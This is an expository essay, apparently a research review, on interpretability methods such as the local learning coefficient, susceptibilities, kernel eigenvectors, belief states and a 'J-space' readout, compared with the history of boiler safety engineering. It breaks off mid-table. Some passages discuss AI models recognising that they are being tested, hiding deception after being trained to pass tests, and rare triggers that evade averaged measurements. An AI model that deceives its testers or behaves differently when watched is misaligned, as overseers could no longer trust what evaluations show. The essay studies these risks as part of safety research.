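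and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). For a single weight u with loss u², the set has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Two weights that matter only through their sum have λ = 1/2 between them, so the LLC measures effective complexity rather than the number of weights.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced the LLC as a measure for deep networks, with an estimator based on random sampling:

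λ̂ = nβ (average of L(w) − L(w\*))

Here w\* is the trained network's weights, L is the network's loss on n examples, and the average runs over weight settings w drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²). The constant β sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ keeps them close to w\*. If γ is negligible, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for the loss u² and 1/4 for u⁴. Researchers sample the weight settings by running gradient descent with added noise.

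The theory also suggests why learning might happen in stages. Ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian inference after n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a learning coefficient 10 higher. Bayesian inference then favours the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples and the more accurate one after that.

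Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for such stages in a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, which gave five stages. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. The two parts of the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, formed in the third and fourth. Other training runs gave similar divisions. However, networks learn by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference, and nobody yet understands in general how the stages of one relate to the stages of the other.

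Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC curve to find when the model changed, which did not require a list of its components. To find out what the model had learned, they tracked phrase statistics and attention patterns that they knew to look for from earlier work on circuits. They therefore needed part of such a list to interpret the changes.

### A test at a billion parameters

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared this geometry with a circuit they had separately identified in Pythia-1B for predicting the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. By removing and altering parts of the model, they assigned 26 of its 144 components to the circuit. They then estimated an LLC for each component by moving only that component's weights. At the end of training, components with higher estimates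 tended to cause more damage when removed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit.

They also found a problem with the usual estimator. It moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the surroundings of the trained network. With γ large enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the restraint. Ji and colleagues instead kept only draws that preserved the predictions. In that region the loss is almost exactly quadratic, and the estimate becomes

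q = ½ Σ τr²μᵢ / (1 + τr²μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, r is the size of the draws and τ plays the role of nβ. A direction with curvature far above 1/(τr²) adds one half, and a much flatter one adds almost nothing. The same kind of formula gives the fraction of a kernel mode that a very wide network learns.

Raising τr² from 10⁴ to 10⁶ increased the count of directions that matter about fifteenfold, so the count depends on the resolution the researcher chooses. The curvatures had no gap separating a high group from a low group. With such a gap, the count would barely depend on τ. These results are evidence against a natural cutoff in Pythia-1B, although they come from a single task and from components measured one at a time.

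Measuring components separately also misses their combined effects. The eight attention heads in the first layer can compensate for one another, so removing all eight does far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. During training, changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the summed damage from single removals (0.71) but not with the damage from removing all eight (0.03).

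### Shifting the data slightly

In physics, the magnetic susceptibility of a material measures how much its magnetization changes in a weak field. One can calculate it from the random fluctuations of the magnetization without applying a field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply this idea to networks. Their "field" is a small shift in the training data, for example towards computer code, so that a fraction h of the data comes from the new source. The observable φ is the rise in loss when only one component's weights move. Its susceptibility is

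χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average over nearby weights, the derivative is taken at h = 0, and L′ is the loss on the new source. The covariance appears because the probability of each weight setting contains the factor exp(−nβL). Shifting the data changes L at the rate L′ − L, so differentiating the average multiplies φ by −nβ(L′ − L), and keeping the total probability at one subtracts the product of the two averages. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to new data without retraining the network.

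The new "source" can be a single token in its context. If changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss tend to raise this token's loss even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues calculated these values for the 16 heads of a language model with the same architecture and size as Hoogland and colleagues' model, and ran a principal component analysis for each layer. The first component was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. In all four training runs, the second component separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. A third component seemed related to matching brackets, but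 less clearly.

This is a good result for a method that starts without any hypothesis about circuits. But the researchers recognized the induction circuit because an earlier study had found it by removing heads, and they interpreted the components using six token patterns they had defined by hand. The component that revealed the circuit also accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so someone who kept 99% of the second layer's variance would have discarded it.

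Later work applies susceptibilities to larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calculates them for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and finds hundreds of clusters, including ones for sentence openings, mathematics and code-like syntax. The result is again a list, but of patterns in the data rather than directions in the activations. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities for a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers, as part of an attempt to remove its biases. The quality of all these estimates depends on the sampling, which Baker and colleagues consider their main limitation. Each component also needs its own set of samples, so the amount of computation grows with the number of components.

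### The kernel of a trained network

The theory of very wide networks assumes a kernel that stays fixed during training. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates a kernel from the trained network instead:

K(x₁, x₂) = Σ (∂f(x₁)/∂w) × (∂f(x₂)/∂w)

The sum runs over the weights w, and f is one of the network's outputs. K is large if the same small weight changes would move the output in the same direction for both inputs. For a set of N inputs, each eigenvector of K assigns a number to each input, so it can serve as a candidate feature. Nobody has proved that these candidates match what a realistic network has learned, and Lin presents the idea as a conjecture to test.

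Her first test was a small network that adds two numbers modulo 29. Researchers already knew that such a network represents the numbers as sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalues of its kernel dropped sharply after the 56th and again after the 112th, and 56 is the number of waves in two families. The first block of eigenvectors matched the waves for the two inputs, and the second matched the waves for their sum and difference. The first block's overlap with the family for one of the inputs was 27.5, where 28 is perfect, and the second block's overlap with the family for the sum was 26.5. Random directions scored about 1.8. The second block's overlap with the sum rose fastest around when the network began to solve examples it hadn't been trained on.

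Greenspan and colleagues listed sudden drops of this kind as possible signs of a natural cutoff. The curvatures of Pythia-1B show no such drop. They come from closely related derivatives, combined over inputs instead of weights. The two spectra are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that sharp drops may be a property of tidy tasks rather than of trained networks in general.

Lin's second test used Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, on 1,024 short passages from children's stories. She took the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel at each of 18 layers and measured how well the best one detected a grammatical property of the next word, such as being a noun. A score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means chance. The kernel's eigenvectors scored higher than the principal components of the activations on 13 of 14 properties, usually by a few hundredths (0.99 against 0.96 for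 nouns, for example). These results are correlations, and Lin did not test whether changing the directions changes the model's behaviour. The eigenvectors also come without labels. A separate grammar-tagging program supplied the properties, so the method finds candidate features for a catalogue but does not replace it.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

All the measurements so far start from derivatives or disturbances of the weights. Another approach predicts from the data what the activations should look like. Suppose the text comes from a hidden Markov model (HMM), a source that jumps between hidden states and emits a token at each jump. A reader who sees only the tokens can predict best by keeping a belief state η, which lists the probability of each hidden state. After token x, the belief becomes

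η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

where entry i, j of the matrix T(x) is the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting x. The new belief depends only on the old belief and the new token, so the reader can discard the rest of the history.

For example, a source might repeat the pattern "0, then 1, then a random bit". A reader who starts without knowing the position and sees "01" can be certain that the random bit comes next. After "10", 0 and 1 should also be equally likely, so both histories give the same prediction for the next token. The token after that has a 100% chance of being 0 if the history was "01", but only a 25% chance if it was "10". A network trained to predict only the next token still has to represent the two histories differently, because the difference affects later predictions.

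Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on small transformers trained on artificial sources. One source had three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. In a second source, many of the 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. For this source, distances between the beliefs decoded from the transformer matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions much less (R² = 0.31).

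Large models show something similar without being trained on such data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 different HMMs. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and source. When the researchers set the part of the activations that the probe had identified to an appropriate belief, the predictions stayed about as good as before, but setting it to an unrelated belief made them much worse.

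This makes the belief state more than a convenient summary in these experiments. But the researchers selected sources that the models predicted well, and these R² values come from positions after the first 15,000 letters. Probes recovered the beliefs less accurately near the start of a sequence. Even late in a sequence, the largest model's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a method that uses the last three to five letters. For most models and sources, the activations contained better predictions than the model gave.

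To apply the method, researchers need to know the source's hidden states, and nobody has a list of these for natural text. The number of joint states could also be enormous. Ten independent sources with three hidden states each have 59,049 joint states, but keeping a separate belief about each source takes only 20 numbers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) develop this idea of splitting a belief into factors. Each factor still needs an interpretation, however, so a factored belief starts to resemble a list of features again.

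The theory also has a gap that matters for safety. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory specifies what an ideal predictor should track but does not predict how a trained network will generalize to sequences outside its training data.

### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a different observable, namely what a model can put into words. Their main subject is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measure how a small change in the activation h at layer ℓ and position t would affect the final layer at the same or a later position t′, and average:

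J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average runs over all such pairs of positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining J with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. An activation that points along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "soccer" now or later. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations.

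In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "soccer" was prominent in the readout. When they swapped the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. With all changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

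The J-space part matters for this particular observable, though not necessarily for others, and ranking by variance would have discarded it, as with the induction circuit. In another experiment, the model read a passage in the past tense. When it was asked to continue the passage, its prediction fitted the tense, although the word "past" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked when the events took place, the word did appear. A word's absence from the readout therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using that information. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex internal reasoning.

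Gurnee and colleagues also use the readout to look for reasoning that a model does not write down. In some safety evaluations, the readout contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized that it was being tested. Removing the representations of these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model did not otherwise show.

The J-space also relies on a list, but that list is the model's existing vocabulary, so researchers don't have to train a dictionary or guess what its latents mean. However, the basic method misses concepts that take more than one token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space directions as a subset of the model's features, with most of the other features outside the J-space.

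The lens averages over prompts to separate the model's general readiness to output a word from the way it uses a concept in one text. But averaging also hides rare effects. If a direction pushes the model towards a word with strength 10 in one prompt out of 1,000 and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 0.01. The lens could therefore miss a concept that the model is ready to express only after an unusual trigger.

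## How do thermodynamics and engineering guarantee safety without microscopic knowledge?

Averaging over a language model's prompts or weights can hide a rare but dangerous effect. The temperature and pressure of steam are also averages, but engineers have relied on them for more than two centuries, starting long before scientists agreed that steam consists of molecules. Some of the engineers' guarantees follow from physical laws, while others depend on tests, safety margins and inspections. Those practices took decades to get right, and many people died in the meantime.

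### A limit on every engine

A heat engine takes heat Q_h from a hot body, turns part of it into work W and passes the remainder, Q_c = Q_h − W, to a cold body. A body at temperature T (in kelvin) gains entropy Q/T when it receives heat Q, and loses the same amount when it gives that heat up. According to the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases. The engine returns to its starting state after every cycle, so only the two bodies count:

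Q_c/T_c − Q_h/T_h ≥ 0

Substituting Q_h − W for Q_c gives

W/Q_h ≤ 1 − T_c/T_h

For a boiler at 450 K and cooling water at 300 K, the right-hand side is 1/3, so no engine working between those temperatures can turn more than a third of its heat into work, whatever its design or material.

Suppose an inventor claims that an engine is 40% efficient. It would take 100 joules of heat from the boiler, produce 40 joules of work and release 60 joules into the cooling water. Those 40 joules of work could drive an ideal engine backwards, as a heat pump, which would take 80 joules from the cooling water and deliver 120 to the boiler. Together, the two machines would move 20 joules from cold to hot with no outside work. The second law originally rested only on the fact that nobody had ever seen this happen.

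Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures of its hot and cold reservoirs, although he thought heat was an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson corrected his account of heat around 1850. Some leading scientists still doubted that atoms existed until about 1908, so this efficiency limit was in use for half a century without an agreed microscopic explanation.

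Statistical mechanics later supplied a microscopic explanation of the second law and showed where the law holds. The chance that random molecular motion lowers the entropy by ΔS is roughly exp(−ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Moving one joule from 300 K to 450 K lowers the entropy by 1/900 of a joule per kelvin, so the chance is about exp(−8 × 10¹⁹). For 10⁻²¹ joules, less than the typical energy of a single molecule, ΔS/k is only 0.08, and such transfers happen all the time. The second law therefore holds on average, and it practically never fails for objects of everyday size.

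Carnot's limit also explains why engineers wanted hotter boilers. At atmospheric pressure water boils at 373 K, which allows an efficiency of at most 20%. Steam at 450 K allows 33%, but its pressure in a boiler is about nine times atmospheric pressure. The limit doesn't depend on the boiler's walls, so an engineer cannot use it to work out whether the walls will withstand that pressure.

### From explosions to rules

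In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares early steam engine makers with today's AI developers. The engine makers steadily improved their engines by tinkering, but in 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which Hoogland likens to interpretable designs, guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases came decades later. He thinks AI safety needs a similar theory because tests alone will not be enough in the long run.

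Historical sources support the outline of this story, with some corrections. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, an engineer's collection from 1872, traces the committee to an explosion in London in 1815. More importantly, nobody put the committee's advice into effect, as software safety specialist Nancy Leveson points out in a 1990s essay that drew the same parallel for computer software (reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Engineers did add safety valves, and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. The engineers didn't understand what went on inside a boiler, and operators had a financial incentive to override the devices.

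The best figures come from American steamboats. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compared explosions on the western rivers with the distance passengers and crew travelled. Their multi-year averages show a steep fall in risk. They calculated the expected value in the table by fitting a model to the years before 1852, when Congress passed a strict safety law, and applying it to the later years.

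| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 4.4 |
| 1847–1851 | 0.88 |
| 1853–1860, expected without the law | 0.64 |
| 1853–1860, actual | 0.23 |

A contributor to Scientific American remembered disasters as "constantly on the increase" before the law. The number of explosions did rise, from 4 to 10 a year, but traffic grew 36-fold between 1825 and 1851, so the risk per mile fell.

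An earlier law, from 1838, had no measurable effect. It required inspections but set no criteria for them, and the inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. The 1852 law had the government pay inspectors and required them to test each boiler yearly by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. It also required licensed engineers, iron plates stamped according to quality, and a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it.

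Between 1831 and 1836, the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran experiments on boilers for the federal government, blowing some up in a quarry. The researchers disproved a popular theory that water in a boiler splits into hydrogen and oxygen, which then explode. They also showed that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowers the pressure, whereas many people had thought it caused explosions by suddenly raising the pressure. Few boatmen heard of these findings until 1849, when the government printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the research. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

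Their analysis supports the suggestion only weakly, because it includes no measure of research. It does include a measure of the law, and the explosion rate after 1852 is only about a third of what they would otherwise expect. Some of that drop may be due to the 1849 report or to better pumps and gauges, which spread in the same years. The research also consisted of experiments on boilers and didn't rely on a theory of molecules. Clausius published his main paper on the kinetic theory of gases in 1857, when the risk per mile had already fallen by about 95% since the 1820s.

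Other histories also put practice first. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes decades of largely empirical progress, in which designers and operators learned from accidents. Bernhardt's *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (2008) treats a controversial safety device, introduced by the US Treasury under the 1852 law, as a failure of scientific technology. But Leveson argues that high-pressure engines became safe only with deeper scientific knowledge of corrosion, materials and the build-up of pressure. This partly supports Hoogland's case for theory, though boilers needed a theory of how they fail, and the theory of heat was only one part of that.

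### What a safety factor covers

Most boiler explosions with a known cause came from weak boilers rather than excessive pressure. Marten listed 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people, and could name a cause for 649. In 389 of these, the boiler was worn out, badly built or had internal tubes too weak for the load. Only 137 involved excessive pressure, for example because someone had wedged a safety valve shut. A safety valve does little to protect a weak boiler that can fail at its ordinary working pressure.

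To make a wall strong enough, engineers calculate its stress and compare it with the strength of the material. In a thin cylinder the stress is

σ = p r / t

where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness of the wall. A boiler 72 inches across with walls 3/8 inch thick has a stress of 9,600 pounds per square inch (psi) at a pressure of 100 psi. Steel plate from around 1900 typically broke at about 55,000 psi, and a riveted seam had perhaps 70% of the plate's strength. The seam could therefore carry about four times the actual stress. This ratio is the safety factor, and it allows for uneven material, corrosion and loads that nobody expected.

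In 1911, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a common code for boilers. In the foreword to the 1943 edition, ASME promised "reasonably certain protection of life and property" and a margin for deterioration in service. For today's code, Ward Vessel and Exchanger's *Allowable Stress* gives the maximum stress as the lower of the material's tensile strength divided by 3.5 and two thirds of the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. A steel with a tensile strength of 490 megapascals (MPa) that starts to deform permanently at 260 MPa may therefore carry up to 140 MPa. The designer takes both values from a table of test results and needs no theory of how iron atoms bond.

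Enforcement seems to matter as much as the rules. Britain enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people there in 1905, compared with 383 in the United States.

Of those 383 people, 58 died in one shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, whose boiler had the dimensions used above. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) reports that an inspector had examined the boiler in December 1904 and found it perfectly safe. Nobody used it again until 19 March, and it exploded the next morning. The plug that should melt when the water runs low was intact, so the water had not run low. The apparent cause was a crack that started where two plates overlapped in a seam. An inspector can't see such a crack from either side until it breaks through the plate.

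The Locomotive belonged to the company that had insured and inspected the boiler, so the company had a motive for calling the crack undetectable. But five experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test could have found it. The district attorney blamed whoever had devised that type of joint. Boiler makers increasingly switched to joints in which the plates meet edge to edge under a cover strip, so that inspectors no longer had to find cracks between overlapping plates.

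Testing samples of the plate would not have helped either. American Machinist describes a four-year-old boiler that burst from a similar crack, although samples from the edges of its plates had passed thorough tests. *Lap Joint Explosions* reports that, after another accident, tests on pieces cut from the failed plate showed material of satisfactory quality.

### Stiffness from the ingredients alone

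We can estimate a material's average quality from samples, which is enough to predict some of its properties, such as stiffness, the stress needed to stretch it by a given fraction. For example, if a composite is 60% glass by volume, with a stiffness of 70 gigapascals (GPa), and 40% plastic, with a stiffness of 3.5 GPa, we can bound the composite's stiffness without knowing how the two are arranged.

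If the materials form layers along the direction of the pull, both stretch by the same fraction and their forces add:

E = 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 43.4 GPa

If the layers lie across the pull, both carry the same stress and the amounts by which they stretch add:

1/E = 0.6/70 + 0.4/3.5, so E = 8.1 GPa

Any other arrangement falls between these values. A stretched material settles into the pattern of deformation that stores the least energy, so assuming any other pattern, such as equal stretching everywhere, can only overestimate its stiffness. A matching argument about stress shows that assuming equal stress everywhere can only underestimate it. (Materials that narrow by different amounts when pulled add a small correction to the upper bound.)

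If we also know that the composite behaves the same in every direction, the range of possible stiffness narrows to between about 12 and 33 GPa for ordinary glass and epoxy resin.

However, the lower bound can drop to zero if even a small part of the material has no stiffness. Suppose 1% of the volume is air. The upper bound hardly changes, but the air could form a thin gap across the whole piece and cut it in two. To rule that out, we need to know something about where the air is. Similarly, when an SAE fails to reconstruct a small part of an activation, we may need to know more than the size of that part to bound its effect.

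### Strength depends on the worst flaw

In 1921, the engineer Alan Griffith explained why glass breaks at stresses far below what its atomic bonds could bear. Consider a crack of length 2a in a plate under stress σ. Per unit of thickness, the crack releases elastic energy πσ²a²/E, while its two new surfaces cost energy 4aγ, where γ is the surface energy. The crack runs on its own once a slight increase in length releases more energy than it costs. Setting the two rates equal gives

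σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

For a crack that starts at the edge, a is roughly its full depth. With E = 70 GPa and γ = 1 joule per square metre, glass with a 1-micrometre crack fails at about 210 MPa, and glass with a 100-micrometre crack at about 21 MPa. Yet in a plate 10 centimetres square, the larger crack lowers the stiffness by less than one part in 100,000, so measuring stiffness alone would not reveal that one plate is ten times as strong as the other.

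Steel takes much more energy to tear than γ suggests, because the metal deforms at the tip of the crack. But if it fails by fast fracture, the stress needed to break it is still roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the crack's length. So if a boiler survives the yearly pressure test of 1852, at one and a half times its working pressure, its largest crack must be less than 1/1.5², or 44%, of the size that would cause failure at the working pressure. The inspector can therefore limit how large the worst crack could be without finding it. The guarantee lasts until the crack has grown by a factor of 2.25, so the next test has to come before then. The only pressure test that The Locomotive mentions for the Brockton boiler was in 1891.

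Large objects are also weaker than small ones because they contain more places for a bad flaw. If each link of a chain has a chance of 1 in 1,000 of breaking under some load, a chain of 1,000 links breaks with a probability of 63%. Waloddi Weibull turned this into a formula in 1939. A piece of volume V under stress σ fails with probability

P = 1 − exp(−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)^m)

Here σ₀ is the stress at which 63% of pieces of a reference volume V₀ fail, and a higher m means that strength varies less from piece to piece. For m = 10, a plausible value for a ceramic, a piece with 1,000 times the volume has half the strength. Its stiffness stays the same and becomes more predictable, because local variations average out.

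The formula also shows how much a safety factor reduces the risk of failure. With a factor of four, pieces of volume V₀ fail about once in a million cases if m is 10, but about once in a thousand if m is 5. To choose the factor, an engineer needs to know how the weakest pieces behave as well as the average strength. Tests on a few dozen pieces seldom include the weakest ones, so the estimate depends on the formula holding far outside the data. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to rare behaviour in language models.

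### Which conditions do trained networks meet?

These guarantees rely on a handful of conditions, and networks meet few of them fully.

| Condition | Guarantee that relies on it | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Conserved quantities | Carnot's limit | none known that limits behaviour |
| Many similar parts | steady temperature and pressure | roughly true of very wide networks before training |
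| Separated scales | stress and stiffness without atoms | unproven, with mixed measurements |
| Repeatable tests | safety factors and pressure tests | exact copies, but no agreed order of severity |
| No adversary | the second law, inspection | often not met |

Training does conserve some quantities. In a network with the output w₁w₂x, training changes w₁ in proportion to w₂ and w₂ in the same proportion to w₁, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant for very small steps. This restricts the weights but not what the network can compute. If w₁² − w₂² is fixed at 1, the product w₁w₂ can still take any value.

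Engineers can impose a limit from outside instead. Leveson describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety interlocks with software. After seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, the manufacturer added hardware safety devices. An interlock that cuts the beam at a set dose works regardless of the error in the software. Likewise, a payment system that rejects transfers above $1,000 would limit the size of each transfer by an AI agent without anyone having to understand the agent. Such limits are reliable, but they exist only for harms that a simple device can measure and block.

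Random fluctuations also average out less in networks than the networks' size suggests. In a litre of air, the molecules' total energy fluctuates randomly by about one part in 10¹¹. The total activity of 1,000 independent neurons would fluctuate by about 3%, and trained neurons are not independent. Components that specialize and cooperate, such as those of the bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, are more like the parts of a machine than the molecules of a gas.

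Separation of scales lets a designer ignore atoms when calculating stress, since a plate 3/8 inch thick is roughly 40 million atoms across. A crack removes this separation because the load on the whole plate determines whether the atomic bonds at the crack's tip break. The evidence for such a separation in neural networks is mixed, even without anything like a crack. Lin's small arithmetic network showed signs of a natural cutoff, but Pythia-1B did not.

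Neural networks are easier to test repeatedly than physical systems, because developers can copy a model exactly, run it a million times without wearing it out, and restart it after a failure. But a pressure test works because a boiler that holds at 150 psi will also hold at 100 psi that day. Nobody has found a comparable scale for prompts. A model may refuse an elaborate request for something dangerous and comply with a plain one in another language. This weakens Hoogland's comparison between pressure tests and tests for dangerous capabilities, since passing a capability test mainly covers the cases tested.

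In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer writes that engineers who estimate the risk of a catastrophe usually have years of failure data and detailed causal models, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay, but it may not represent the views of everyone there. The largest single risk that managers of a well-run refinery routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a concrete figure for the risk that remains after its safety measures.

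Failure data are not always necessary. The same essay describes how Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier cases to count, but they understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the risk. AI developers have neither a long record of failures nor comparable laws.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Molecules do not cooperate to defeat a safety valve. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that heats one side of a box without doing work, by opening a door only for fast molecules. Physicists later argued that the being must eventually erase its records, which produces at least as much entropy as the sorting removed, so the second law holds even against this adversary. No comparable law is known to limit someone who searches for a prompt that makes a model misbehave.

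Boilers had human adversaries, such as crews who weighed down the valves, and a locked case was a fairly good defence. With a trained model, the problem can lie inside the system under test. The essay for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre in the boot. If a model deceives its testers during a test, the failure is evident. But if developers then train it to pass that test, it may learn to deceive without being caught, and the failure becomes hidden. Cracks in a boiler can also stay hidden, but they don't change in response to the inspector's methods.

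Hoogland wants theory partly because of a closely related problem, that two models can behave identically in training but differently once people use them. He hopes that the geometry of the loss around a model's weights can reveal which algorithm the model has learned. In his analogy with physics, loss corresponds to energy and complexity to entropy. According to singular learning theory, an ideal Bayesian learner with learning coefficient λ, trained on n examples, has an average excess loss of about λ/n on new data from the same source.

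This result is much weaker than the second law. With λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the average excess loss is 0.001. A single type of input that occurs once in 10,000 cases and raises the loss by 10 each time would account for all of it. For data from a different source, Hoogland proposes to expand the model's behaviour in the size of the change, starting with the susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues measured. He hopes a few terms will be enough, as they often are in physics. However, such an expansion can fail at a sudden transition, just as measurements of water's volume between 90 and 99 °C do not predict that it will turn to steam at 100 °C.

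The engineer writing for MIRI also thinks theory would help. He roughly estimates that a demonstrated ability to predict an artificial mind's behavior and change its motives directly might cut the risk of extinction ten- or a hundredfold, if developers used it. He doesn't expect that science within a few years, so he wants an international agreement not to build superintelligent AI until the science exists. Boiler safety improved before the theory was complete, but engineers had more than a thousand explosions to study, and each destroyed at most a ship or a factory. Leveson warned in the 1990s that for some computer-controlled systems even a few accidents may be disastrous. Engineers of such systems need grounds for confidence before the first failure.

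## What safety claim could a coarse description support that a catalogue cannot?

With a coarse description, engineers could in principle limit the effect of detail that nobody has examined. Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that, given the coarse variables, no change confined to the discarded directions can move a chosen observable by more than ε. If c stands for the coarse variables, r for the discarded ones and X for the observable, this means

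|X(c, r) − X(c, r′)| ≤ ε for every c and all permitted r and r′

They have rare and potentially catastrophic changes in mind. If the bound held for, say, the probability that a model reveals a password, nobody would need to know what r contains. A catalogue can't provide such a bound, because a part missing from it could have any effect.

### How coarse variables could screen off detail

Greenspan and colleagues hope to get this guarantee from a property they call hierarchical conditional independence. A series of descriptions from coarse to fine has this property if, once we know the variables at any one level, the finer levels add no information about the observable. It resembles the informational closure that Rosas and colleagues define, but it has to hold at every level.

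Whether a coarse description can support a safety claim depends on which observable the claim is about. The head office of a retail chain can add up its total profit from regional figures without looking at single shops, but it can't tell from those figures whether any shop lost money. A region that earned 100 may have two shops that each earned 50, or one that earned 120 and one that lost 20.

In a footnote, Greenspan and colleagues say that they think a probabilistic version is within reach. One way to write it is

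P(|X − X̂(c)| > ε) ≤ δ

where X̂(c) is the prediction from the coarse variables and δ is a small probability. This limits how often the discarded detail causes a large error, but not how large the error can get. They would prefer the strict version, and they expect to establish it first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

### A hundredfold gap

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of its activations, and we discard some of the directions. The weights on the discarded directions form a vector of length 0.5. On ordinary data, the activations along these directions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the discarded part typically shifts the output by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If someone pushes the activations by one unit along the weight vector, the output shifts by 0.5. The worst-case error is therefore 100 times the average-case error.

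The worst case depends on which activations we permit, and perhaps no real input can produce a push of one unit. But a large shift in the output doesn't require unusually large activations. With 400 discarded directions, the discarded part of an ordinary activation has a length of about 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. If an input produced a discarded part of this length that lined up with the weights, the output would shift by 0.1, 20 times the typical shift.

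The probabilistic version depends on the shape of the distribution. A shift of 0.05 is ten standard deviations. If the discarded part is Gaussian, the chance of such a shift is about 2 in 10²³. If we know only the standard deviation, we can guarantee only that it happens in at most 1% of cases.

Greenspan and colleagues also suggest disturbing only the discarded directions and checking whether the observable stays within its tolerance. This test can refute a bound but not prove one. In the example, a unit push in a random direction typically shifts the output by only 0.025, so someone who tried a few random pushes would underestimate the worst case about twentyfold.

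### What each approach has to show

Both approaches rest on premises that researchers would have to establish for the model in question.

| Approach | Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
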